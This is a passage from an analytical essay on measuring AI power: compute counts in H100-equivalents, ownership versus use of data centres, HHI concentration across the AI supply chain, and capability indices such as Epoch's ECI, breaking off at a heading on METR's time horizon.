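The simplest unit is a chip, but chips differ greatly in speed. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it, converts chip counts into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the group divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3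 million H100-equivalents.

The choice of unit can change a comparison a lot. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Their figures, together with those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, give four different ratios:

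| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a percentage of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 113,000 | about 440,000 | 26 |
| Electric power for computing (megawatts) | 170 | 946 | 18 |
| Capital cost ($ billion) | 6.4 | 35.8 | 18 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7 |

Horinger has a quarter as many chips as Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, mainly because Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, while the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Huawei's chips also do less work per watt. H100-equivalents are therefore much better than megawatts for comparing how quickly each site could train a model, though megawatts are the right measure for someone worried about the electricity grid.

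Huawei has not published a list of the chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it. They measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers in the buildings could draw. This gave 286 megawatts for the four buildings with heavy cooling, one of which was not yet running. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, 304 megawatts from the electrical substation and 230 from the backup generators. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use.

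The 90% interval for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. The 7% is therefore imprecise, but it is fairly safe to conclude that Colossus 2 is many times larger. The United States doesn't necessarily have 14 times China's compute, because a country can spread its chips over many sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another Chinese site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents.

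Counting chips in H100-equivalents also requires an exchange rate, which is based only on peak speed. Epoch AI acknowledges that a chip's usefulness depends on the task, and peak speed leaves out memory and how well thousands of chips work together. Using this rate resembles CINC's assumption that every soldier counts the same, but it is a much milder assumption because engineers can test two chips on the same task.

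### What goes into the total

An analyst can count the stock of chips in existence or the flow of new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of the year was less than a year old. At that rate, a company that starts with 10% of the stock and buys 40% of the new capacity ends the year with 30% of the total. Flows are therefore a good early sign of how shares of the stock will change, although one large order can distort a single quarter's figures.

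Another choice is whether to count all compute or only what developers use for training. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for *inference* (running models for users) and has no current plans to train on them. These chips would raise China's share of all compute but not its share of training compute. However, developers can switch many chips between inference and training, so a figure for training compute depends partly on their current plans.

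Shares also depend on whether the total covers only known sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 systems and found that the United States hosted 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. Lists like this favour countries whose companies publicise what they build. Totals based on chip sales avoid the need to find every site, but researchers then have to estimate who bought the chips.

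The gap between the two countries looks smaller when data centres of every kind are counted. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts and Chinese capacity at over 24, or 43% of the American figure. Many of these data centres do ordinary work such as hosting websites. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, so for some national comparisons the quality of the data may matter more than the choice of definition.

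### Who gets the credit

A data centre can have a host country, an owner, an operator, a tenant that rents its chips, and a company that supplied them. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 50 in country X and 50 in country Y. Companies from Y own all 50 units at home and 30 of those in X, and companies from X own the other 20. Country X's share of the world's compute is then 50% by territory but 20% by ownership.

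Now suppose that companies from X rent those 30 units, and that companies from Y designed every chip in both countries:

| Who gets the credit | X's share (%) | Y's share (%) | Concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Owner's country | 20 | 80 | 6,800 |
| Tenant's country | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Chip designer's country | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

So X has half of the world's compute, a fifth of it or none, although no chip has moved.

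Public cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet, show a similar pattern. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, proposed measuring a country's position by the compute on its territory, by the nationality of the data centres' owners and by the nationality of the chip suppliers. They studied nine providers that together hold about 70% of the global market.

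The team found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips. Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty* places 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. But according to The Decoder, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. Counting clusters by operator instead of location therefore raises the American share from 20% to 66% and lowers the European share from 20% to 5%. These are not shares of computing capacity, because each cluster counts once however many chips it holds.

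*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring capacity because it weighted projects by the money invested in them. It covered 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the value. Chinese companies operated 8%, accounting for 5% of the value, though these figures probably understate China's share because public data are scarce.

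Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators of projects making up 36% of the value. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 84%, and would be 75% if the unidentified projects resembled the identified ones. American companies still seem to run much of the world's foreign data centre capacity, but 48% is better read as a minimum for this sample than as a best guess.

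Owners and tenants can also be rivals. Colossus 1, an older data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which develops its own models. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceXAI's competitor Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's capacity. An analyst who counts by ownership would credit SpaceXAI with 276,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic is using.

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

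The best-known estimates of who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch estimated total chip sales, largely from the makers' revenue and average prices. It then divided the chips among owners using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It put chips it couldn't assign in an "Other" category.

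By this method, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI has also published an estimate of about two thirds for the five companies, up from roughly 60%. The two estimates differ by several points, but the rise is nearly the same.

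Use is far less concentrated in the companies best known for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Google and Meta own a great deal, but their AI laboratories share it with other parts of the business, such as the systems that choose what to show people on Instagram. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each laboratory used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column divides these estimates by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference estimate of the compute then in operation:

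| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had also found that the five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models and AI for other purposes, such as video recommendation and biology research.

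The five laboratories' share was probably less than half, but that depends on how long new chips take to start working and on which compute is counted. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The figure of 16 million assumes a delay of three months. With a delay of six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five laboratories' share would be 51%. The estimates also leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI earns money from this compute but doesn't control it, so it could reasonably be counted or left out.

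The trend in these shares is clearer than their level. Both ownership and use of compute became more concentrated in 2025, at least among the leading companies. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled that year while the world's tripled, so its share rose. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with two laboratories that start with 20% of the total between them and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, though their growth would have to slow as less compute was left with other companies.

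China's position depends much more on what an analyst includes. Epoch AI's 5% is about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, estimates about 2.7 million with both included. By October the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, had put the total at 4.6 million, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The total surely grew during those months, but the estimates differ too much in scope to yield a growth rate.

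ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing capacity from demand. It calculated that the country's AI services and training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20% of capacity was in use at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The close match with 2.7 million is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk considered use rates from 10% to 30% plausible, and these would give a total of between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

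### From compute to power

Even a perfect count of compute would measure only resources. Clancy and Naugle recognise part of this problem, so they count a country's advanced models as well as its compute. They measure its "AI sovereignty" by the share of both that it controls itself. The share alone can mislead because it leaves out how much the country controls. A country that controls all of its 10 units of compute scores 100%, while one that controls 60 of its 100 units scores 60%, despite controlling six times as much.

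Training methods improve, so the same result takes fewer operations each year. Suppose the compute needed for some task falls to a quarter every year. An actor with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can then do the task two years after the leader. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training but leads by only about six and a half months in what its models can do. The institute's analysis implied a lead of 13 months from compute alone. It attributed much of the difference to *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. (China rejects American accusations of malicious distillation.)

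One can therefore infer little about power from a ratio of 16 to 1 without knowing how much a lead of a few months matters. For a hospital that wants a model to read X-rays, a delay of half a year may hardly matter. But if two governments are looking for flaws in each other's software, the one that is six months ahead may find and fix most of them first.

A company can train models on rented chips, which the owner can't use while the tenant has them. But the owner may be able to raise the price or end the contract. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a country relying on foreign data centres is exposed to price rises, espionage and political interference. How much power the owner has over the tenant depends on the contract and on whether the tenant can go elsewhere. Anthropic rents from several providers, so none of them has as much power over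 it as a sole supplier would. SpaceX also might not want to lose the up to $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays for its capacity in the Colossus data centres.

Governments can also control computing power through law. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Suppose that in the two-country example each government can order a shutdown on either ground. X can stop the 50 units on its territory. Y can stop the 50 on its own territory and the 30 that its companies own in X, for a total of 80. The two figures add up to 130, although there are only 100 units, because those 30 are counted twice. X can keep only 20 units running without Y's agreement, while Y can keep 50 running without X's.

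The power to stop compute therefore doesn't divide into shares of a fixed total. X still ranks below Y, because Y can stop more compute and keep more running, but neither the 50:50 nor the 20:80 split describes their relationship well.

Richardson and colleagues quote an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the remainder, the American government has some legal claim over about 76% of the total. This figure is rough because the two percentages measure capacity differently. Richardson and colleagues point out that control also depends on enforcement, agreements between countries and whether the company cooperates.

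The state where a data centre stands usually has the more direct means of enforcement, because it can send the police. Vili Lehdonvirta, who also worked on the cloud study, told TIME that a government with infrastructure on its territory can enforce compliance. That seems right for stopping or inspecting a facility, but making it do useful work is harder if the foreign operator withdraws its engineers and software. The European Union seems to take both points seriously. According to Tech Policy Press, its Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers with different requirements for European ownership and for location.

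Power also depends on how the compute is used. A laboratory that uses half its compute to serve users may gain influence over what those users read, while one that uses nearly all of it for research may gain a better model next year. Meta's recommendation systems might shape public debate without improving its ability to train an advanced model. A single share of compute combines all these uses, so it doesn't show the scope of the holder's power.

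### When compute limits what an actor can do

The best defence of compute as a proxy is that it sets an upper bound. It doesn't show what an actor will do, but it can show what the actor couldn't do with AI even if everything else went well. The number of operations a data centre can perform is at most its peak speed multiplied by the time available:

Maximum operations = peak operations per second × seconds

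Horinger's estimated peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or at most 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would take Horinger about two years at full speed and Colossus 2 about 53 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. So if Huawei has only this site available, it cannot complete such a run within three months, however talented its engineers are. This holds despite the uncertainty about the chips, since even at the top of the interval Horinger would need over a year.

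This argument requires counting all the computing power the actor could obtain, including by renting or seizing it. Judged by what it owned, Anthropic would have seemed unable to train any large model in 2025, but it was using over a million H100-equivalents. National figures that leave out foreign clouds have the same problem. According to the Institute for Progress, those clouds supply about 22% of China's compute now and will supply about 32% by the end of 2027.

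The bound is most informative when the actor has far less compute than a task needs and can't quickly get more. It shows almost nothing about Google, which has enough compute for nearly any task that people have worried about. For everyone else the bound weakens with time, because the number of operations a task needs keeps falling, so a limit based on last year's training methods may no longer hold.

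This measure is also easier to apply to a single project than to power in general. Compute limits how large a model an actor can train in a given time and how many copies of it can run at once, and an engineer can estimate both. It doesn't limit how persuasive the model's answers are, how much a government depends on the company that supplies them, or how well an actor can obstruct others. For example, a country with almost no data centres may still make a machine that every chip factory needs.

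## Market shares and concentration indices

Market shares let analysts compare companies that sell different things, such as the cloud provider Amazon, the chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML. ASML hardly appears in a count of computing power, but it has 100% of the market for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the HHI, the sum of squared percentage shares, to compare the stages of AI production, which the paper calls layers. The most *downstream* layer is the models that people use, and the most *upstream* is the minerals that go into chips and power equipment. These are some of the results:

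| Layer | Whose shares | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Developers | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Companies | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
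| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Leading-edge lithography | Companies | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working chip. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and only models and cloud services fall below that threshold. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies has focused on the least concentrated layers.

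The threshold is itself a convention. Until 2023 it was 2,500, and by that standard chip design software would not count as highly concentrated.

By contrast, Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, describes a model layer that a few firms dominate through their control of training data and computing resources. The disagreement is partly about which market to measure.

### Where the cloud and usage figures come from

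The cloud score of 1,410 is the sum of the squares of three market shares. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small companies that a source lumps together, so the published scores are minimums. The omission matters little for cloud. Google was nearly four times as large as the fourth company, Alibaba, so the rest of the market could add at most about 130 points.

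Rounding matters more for trends. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the three companies had shares of 30%, 20% and 13% in the second quarter of 2025, and 28%, 20% and 15% a year later. Their combined share stayed at 63%, while the HHI fell from 1,469 to 1,409. But the shares are rounded to whole percentages, and an error of half a point in Amazon's share alone would move the index by almost 30, so rounding could account for the whole fall.

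The cloud market includes servers that businesses rent for ordinary websites and databases, and it leaves out computers that companies run for their own use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had only 14% of cloud revenue. The layers also overlap. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* lists OpenAI, which most people think of as a model developer, among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers.

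The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest model developer had 19% of usage there, no other reached 16%, and the HHI was 1,149. Akimitsu labels this a proxy. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch easily between models, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that have a contract with a single developer. The figure therefore probably understates concentration in the wider market.

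Even on one platform there are several ways to count usage. OpenRouter ranks models by *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, but its market-share chart counts requests. The chart counts a one-line question the same as a request to summarise a book, though the book request uses far more tokens.

### Redrawing the market

An analyst also has to decide which companies are independent of each other. If two companies with shares *a* and *b* count as one, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because

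(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*

An OpenRouter leaderboard from 2025 gave xAI 28.6% of tokens, Google 19.6%, Anthropic 13.2% and OpenAI 9.5%, with three others between 5% and 6%. These seven shares give an HHI of 1,559. But Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found public reports of ties between the two companies in 44 of the 48 months from November 2022 to October 2026. Counting them as one company adds about 517 points (2 × 19.6 × 13.2), which raises the HHI to 2,076 and puts the market above the threshold.

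Neither figure is quite right. Google and Anthropic sell competing models, so they aren't one company, but Google has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so they aren't fully independent either. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so merging all the partners would mean counting Amazon and Google as one company, although they compete in the cloud market.

Measuring market share by revenue instead of usage can change who leads. Akimitsu reports that Chinese developers had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American developers 33%. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), token counts understate the position of premium developers, whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. American developers would lead on revenue if their tokens cost on average just over twice as much as Chinese ones, and would have 83% of the revenue if they cost ten times as much.

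Shares of usage and revenue can also diverge over time. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that cheap Chinese models helped nearly triple the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter within a few months, while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. Nvidia offers one popular model there for free, which adds to its share of usage but not to its share of revenue.

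The choice of holder has the largest effect. A later OpenRouter ranking lists the ten most-used models by tokens processed. Four Chinese companies made seven of them, with three from DeepSeek and two from Tencent, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Google made one each.

The same tokens give three very different scores:

| Who counts as one holder | HHI among the ten models |
|---|---|
| Each model | 1,311 |
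| Each developer | 1,971 |
| Each country | 6,007 |

Grouping holders together can only raise the index. This affects Akimitsu's comparison, which measures most layers by company but minerals by country. Regrouping the other layers by country gives:

| Layer | By company | By country |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 1,149 | about 5,450 |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | at least 3,969 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
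| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The cloud figure is the square of the three American companies' combined 63% share. The memory figure assumes company shares of 57%, 22% and 21%, which reproduce the published score, and combines those of the two South Korean suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung. Lithography scores almost nine times as high as model usage when measured by company, but less than twice as high when measured by country. Concentration by country still tends to rise upstream, but much less steeply than concentration by company.

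Akimitsu recognises that the model layer looks competitive by company but concentrated by country, and finds that the HHI for frontier models released by each country's developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released up to July and matches a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to 5,198. In the full year 2025, China released 79 of the 164 models and America 68, which implies an HHI of about 4,040.

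Whether to measure market shares by company or by country depends on who makes the decision being studied. Companies usually set their own prices, so questions about prices should use company shares. If a government can stop all its companies from exporting, questions about export restrictions should use country shares.

### Counting relationships instead of sales

Cen and colleagues measured concentration using relationships between organisations instead of sales. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google, month by month, for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then extracted pairs of related organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared, the team had a network of 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 relationships. They checked 50 relationships by hand and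 fully confirmed 45. Of the other five, they could not check four and found one error in the fifth.

For concentration, they kept established relationships between companies and calculated each company's share of the total. The HHI is on the 10,000-point scale here, and the last column gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score:

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | HHI | Equal companies |
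|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 200 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 360 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 260 | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 120 | 83 |

Cen and colleagues call the network highly concentrated, and its Gini coefficients, which run from 0 for equality to nearly 1, support that description. Yet every HHI is far below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The two measures differ because the Gini depends heavily on how many tiny companies the analyst includes. If three companies each hold a third of a market, the Gini is 0 and the HHI is 3,333. Adding 97 companies with almost no share raises the Gini to about 0.97 and barely changes the HHI.

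The two measures also show opposite trends. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising, because the Gini and the share of the top 10% have roughly trended upwards. But they also report that the number of equal companies has risen, so concentration measured by the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when the leaders' shares shrink while many small companies join the network.

These scores are not comparable with Akimitsu's. Every relationship has two ends, so no company can have more than half of the total. A relationship also counts again in each month that documents mention it, so the scores partly measure publicity. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months and counts 48 times, while a large supply contract that the press reports once counts once.

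A contract worth $1 million also counts as much as one worth $1 billion. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration, and hardware provides some evidence for this. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. That share alone gives an HHI of 7,396, compared with 540 for relationships in compute and hardware.

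The network is more useful for finding out who depends on whom. Google has the most relationships, but TSMC comes first on SpringRank, a score that places suppliers above their customers. A company with few customers can still matter to everyone who buys from those customers.

### Concentration and market power

Economists define *market power* as a company's ability to influence its price, and usually measure it by how far the price exceeds *marginal cost*, the cost of making one more unit. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, explains how this relates to the HHI in the Cournot model, where companies sell identical goods and each decides how much to produce:

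*L* = *H* / *ε*

Here *L* is the average margin as a fraction of the price, and *H* is the HHI divided by 10,000. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Two markets can both have an HHI of 1,800 but different margins. The average margin is 9% of the price in a market where *ε* is 2, and 36% in one where *ε* is 0.5 because buyers find it harder to do without the product.

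In this model, higher concentration goes with higher margins when demand stays the same. Syverson describes another model in which higher concentration goes with lower margins. Companies sell different versions of a product and have different costs. When buyers find it easier to switch, the lowest-cost producers take customers from the others, so concentration rises while margins fall. A service like OpenRouter could have this effect if it led most developers to move to one cheap AI model. Syverson concludes that concentration is a result of competition, not a cause, and can accompany either more competition or less.

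Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019) argue in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* that concentration has no well-defined effect on prices. A merger and a cost-saving invention can both raise concentration and margins, but the merger may harm buyers while the invention helps them. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to study demand, costs and how companies compete in the particular industry.

These warnings are not a defence of large companies. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers. But Shapiro (2019) also argues in *Protecting Competition in the American Economy* that the growth of such companies justifies stricter merger control.

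Economists still disagree about how to read the American evidence. *Trends in Competition in the United States* (Shapiro and Yurukoglu, 2024) re-examines the studies behind the claim that competition has weakened. The competition-policy website The Sling objects that the paper's method could never find rising concentration. It adds that companies in an unconcentrated market can still end up charging monopoly prices if they all use the same pricing software.

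Akimitsu answers the problem of market definition by arguing that each upstream layer is a single step for which buyers have few or no substitutes. This argument is convincing for lithography but weaker for cloud services, which cover many kinds of work. Akimitsu also accepts that even a high share may not let a seller raise prices if new companies can enter easily or the buyer is powerful too.

### Equal scores and unequal control

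The HHI provides a common scale for how unequally something is held, but it doesn't measure how much control the holder gains. Advanced packaging and rare-earth processing both score 8,100, because in each case one holder has 90%. In packaging the holder is TSMC, a company that would lose income by turning customers away. In rare earths it is China, whose government can require every processor in the country to get an export licence and may accept the lost sales for a political purpose.

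Markets with similar scores can also differ in how long control lasts. Gallium scores 9,804, but it is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production if plants installed equipment to recover it. A second maker of advanced lithography machines would be harder to create, so ASML's position is probably much more durable, even though the two scores differ by only 2%.

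A scarce input may also have no dominant holder. New power plants in the United States typically wait about five years to connect to the grid. This limits who can build data centres, but an HHI for electricity companies would not measure the delay.

### From market share to power over others

The case for treating concentration as a warning sign is strongest when a company or country controls something that others need and can't replace. Akimitsu draws on the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, who describe *foreclosure*, in which a company uses its control of a bottleneck to deny rivals access. The company has power over its rivals in Dahl's sense if the threat of losing access changes what they do.

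The threat can be to cut off supply rather than to raise the price. Suppose gallium accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip. A tenfold increase in its price would raise the cost of the chip by only 0.9%, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. These measures show that China was willing to use its position, but not what it obtained from the United States by doing so.

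The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman apply similar reasoning to states. In Akimitsu's summary, a state with authority over the central points of an economic network can cut off its adversaries, which they call the chokepoint effect, and gather information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Market share is a better guide to the chokepoint effect than to the panopticon effect. A supplier with 20% of a market usually can't stop a buyer from going elsewhere, but a cloud provider with 20% might still handle enough data to reveal a great deal.

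Wealth can also lead to political power. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. *The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem* likewise argues that dominant firms turn economic power into political power.

The HHI ignores the size of a market, which matters when power comes from money spent on lobbying. World gallium production in 2025 was about 909,000 kilograms, which would be worth less than $1 billion even at $1,000 a kilogram. Amazon's cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Gallium has a far higher HHI than cloud computing and may give whoever controls it more power to halt production, but cloud computing brings in much more money that a company could spend on lobbying. The ranking of the layers therefore depends on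 which kind of power is being measured.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how a provider can control its customers through its terms of service, without cutting them off or lobbying. The provider can use these terms to set what research customers may do or when they lose their accounts, much as public rules would. Marciniak considers the risk to people's rights greatest when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. An HHI gives some evidence about whether customers can replace the provider, but almost none about the other three conditions.

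The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) can mislead even about how easily customers can replace a provider, because providers that seem independent may share a supplier. If a dozen model developers each have a twelfth of the market, the HHI is 833. But if they all rent computers from the same cloud company, a customer who switches developers still depends on that company.

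## Capability indices and the gap between leaders and followers

A company with little computing power of its own and a small share of the market can still train the model that does best on a hard test. Analysts compare what models can do with a capability index, which gives each model one score based on its results on many tests. They use the scores to estimate how far one developer or country is behind another. They also often compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with *closed* models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls.

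### A scale built from test difficulty

Few models take all the same tests. Developers stop using a test once every new model gets nearly full marks, and models from 2023 would score close to zero on many tests written since. Examiners face the same problem when they compare students who took different exams, and they often solve it with *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student at the same time.

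Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 tests, and models that took several of them show which are harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. A model with capability *C* that takes a test of difficulty *D* should get:

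Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce the models' actual scores.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1. Models at 150 and 158 on the index would score 50% and 69%, while models at 170 and 178 would score 88% and 94%. Both pairs are 8 points apart on the index, but the gap in test scores is 19 percentage points for the weaker pair and 6 for the stronger one.

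Predictions depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of them. The zero is therefore a convention, and so is the unit. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. This makes the ECI an interval scale at best. One can ask whether a lead has doubled, but it is meaningless to say that a model at 159 is 6% more capable than one at 150, or that a developer holds a share of the world's total ECI.

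Even leads are hard to compare over time, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in. In October 2025 it put the average gap between closed and open-weight models at about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the data it published in May 2026, o3 and GPT-5 are only 2.7 points apart. The average gap in that data is 8 points, but because the scale has changed, this doesn't mean the gap has grown by a point.

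A single score also works best if models that are better at one thing are better at most others, which may not always be the case. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a big step forward in programming, but its geometric reasoning was about as good as a young child's.

### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its Intelligence Index more simply. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four equally weighted categories (office work, coding, science and general knowledge). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the category scores of the model Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Its total score, 26.0, is their average.

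As with CINC, the weights set exchange rates, in this case between tests. The largest office-work test produces an Elo rating, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a head-to-head comparison. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 400 Elo points adds 3 points to the index. A gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test with the same weight, also adds 3 points. Few users are likely to value these two improvements equally.

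Most of the other components are pass rates, which have a true zero when a model passes nothing, but the Elo rating has no true zero because someone chose 500 as its starting point. So the index is also an interval scale at best, and the size of a gap depends on the weights and on how hard the test writers made the tasks.

Artificial Analysis partly acknowledges that the right weights depend on the purpose. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real work in that field. This resembles Baldwin's advice to say what someone is trying to do before counting their resources.

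A fixed list of tests also goes out of date. Artificial Analysis replaced its list in the autumn of 2026, and by 2 November only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's collection had a total score under the new version. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed. For comparisons over long periods, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* offers a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory like the ECI.

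### METR's time horizon

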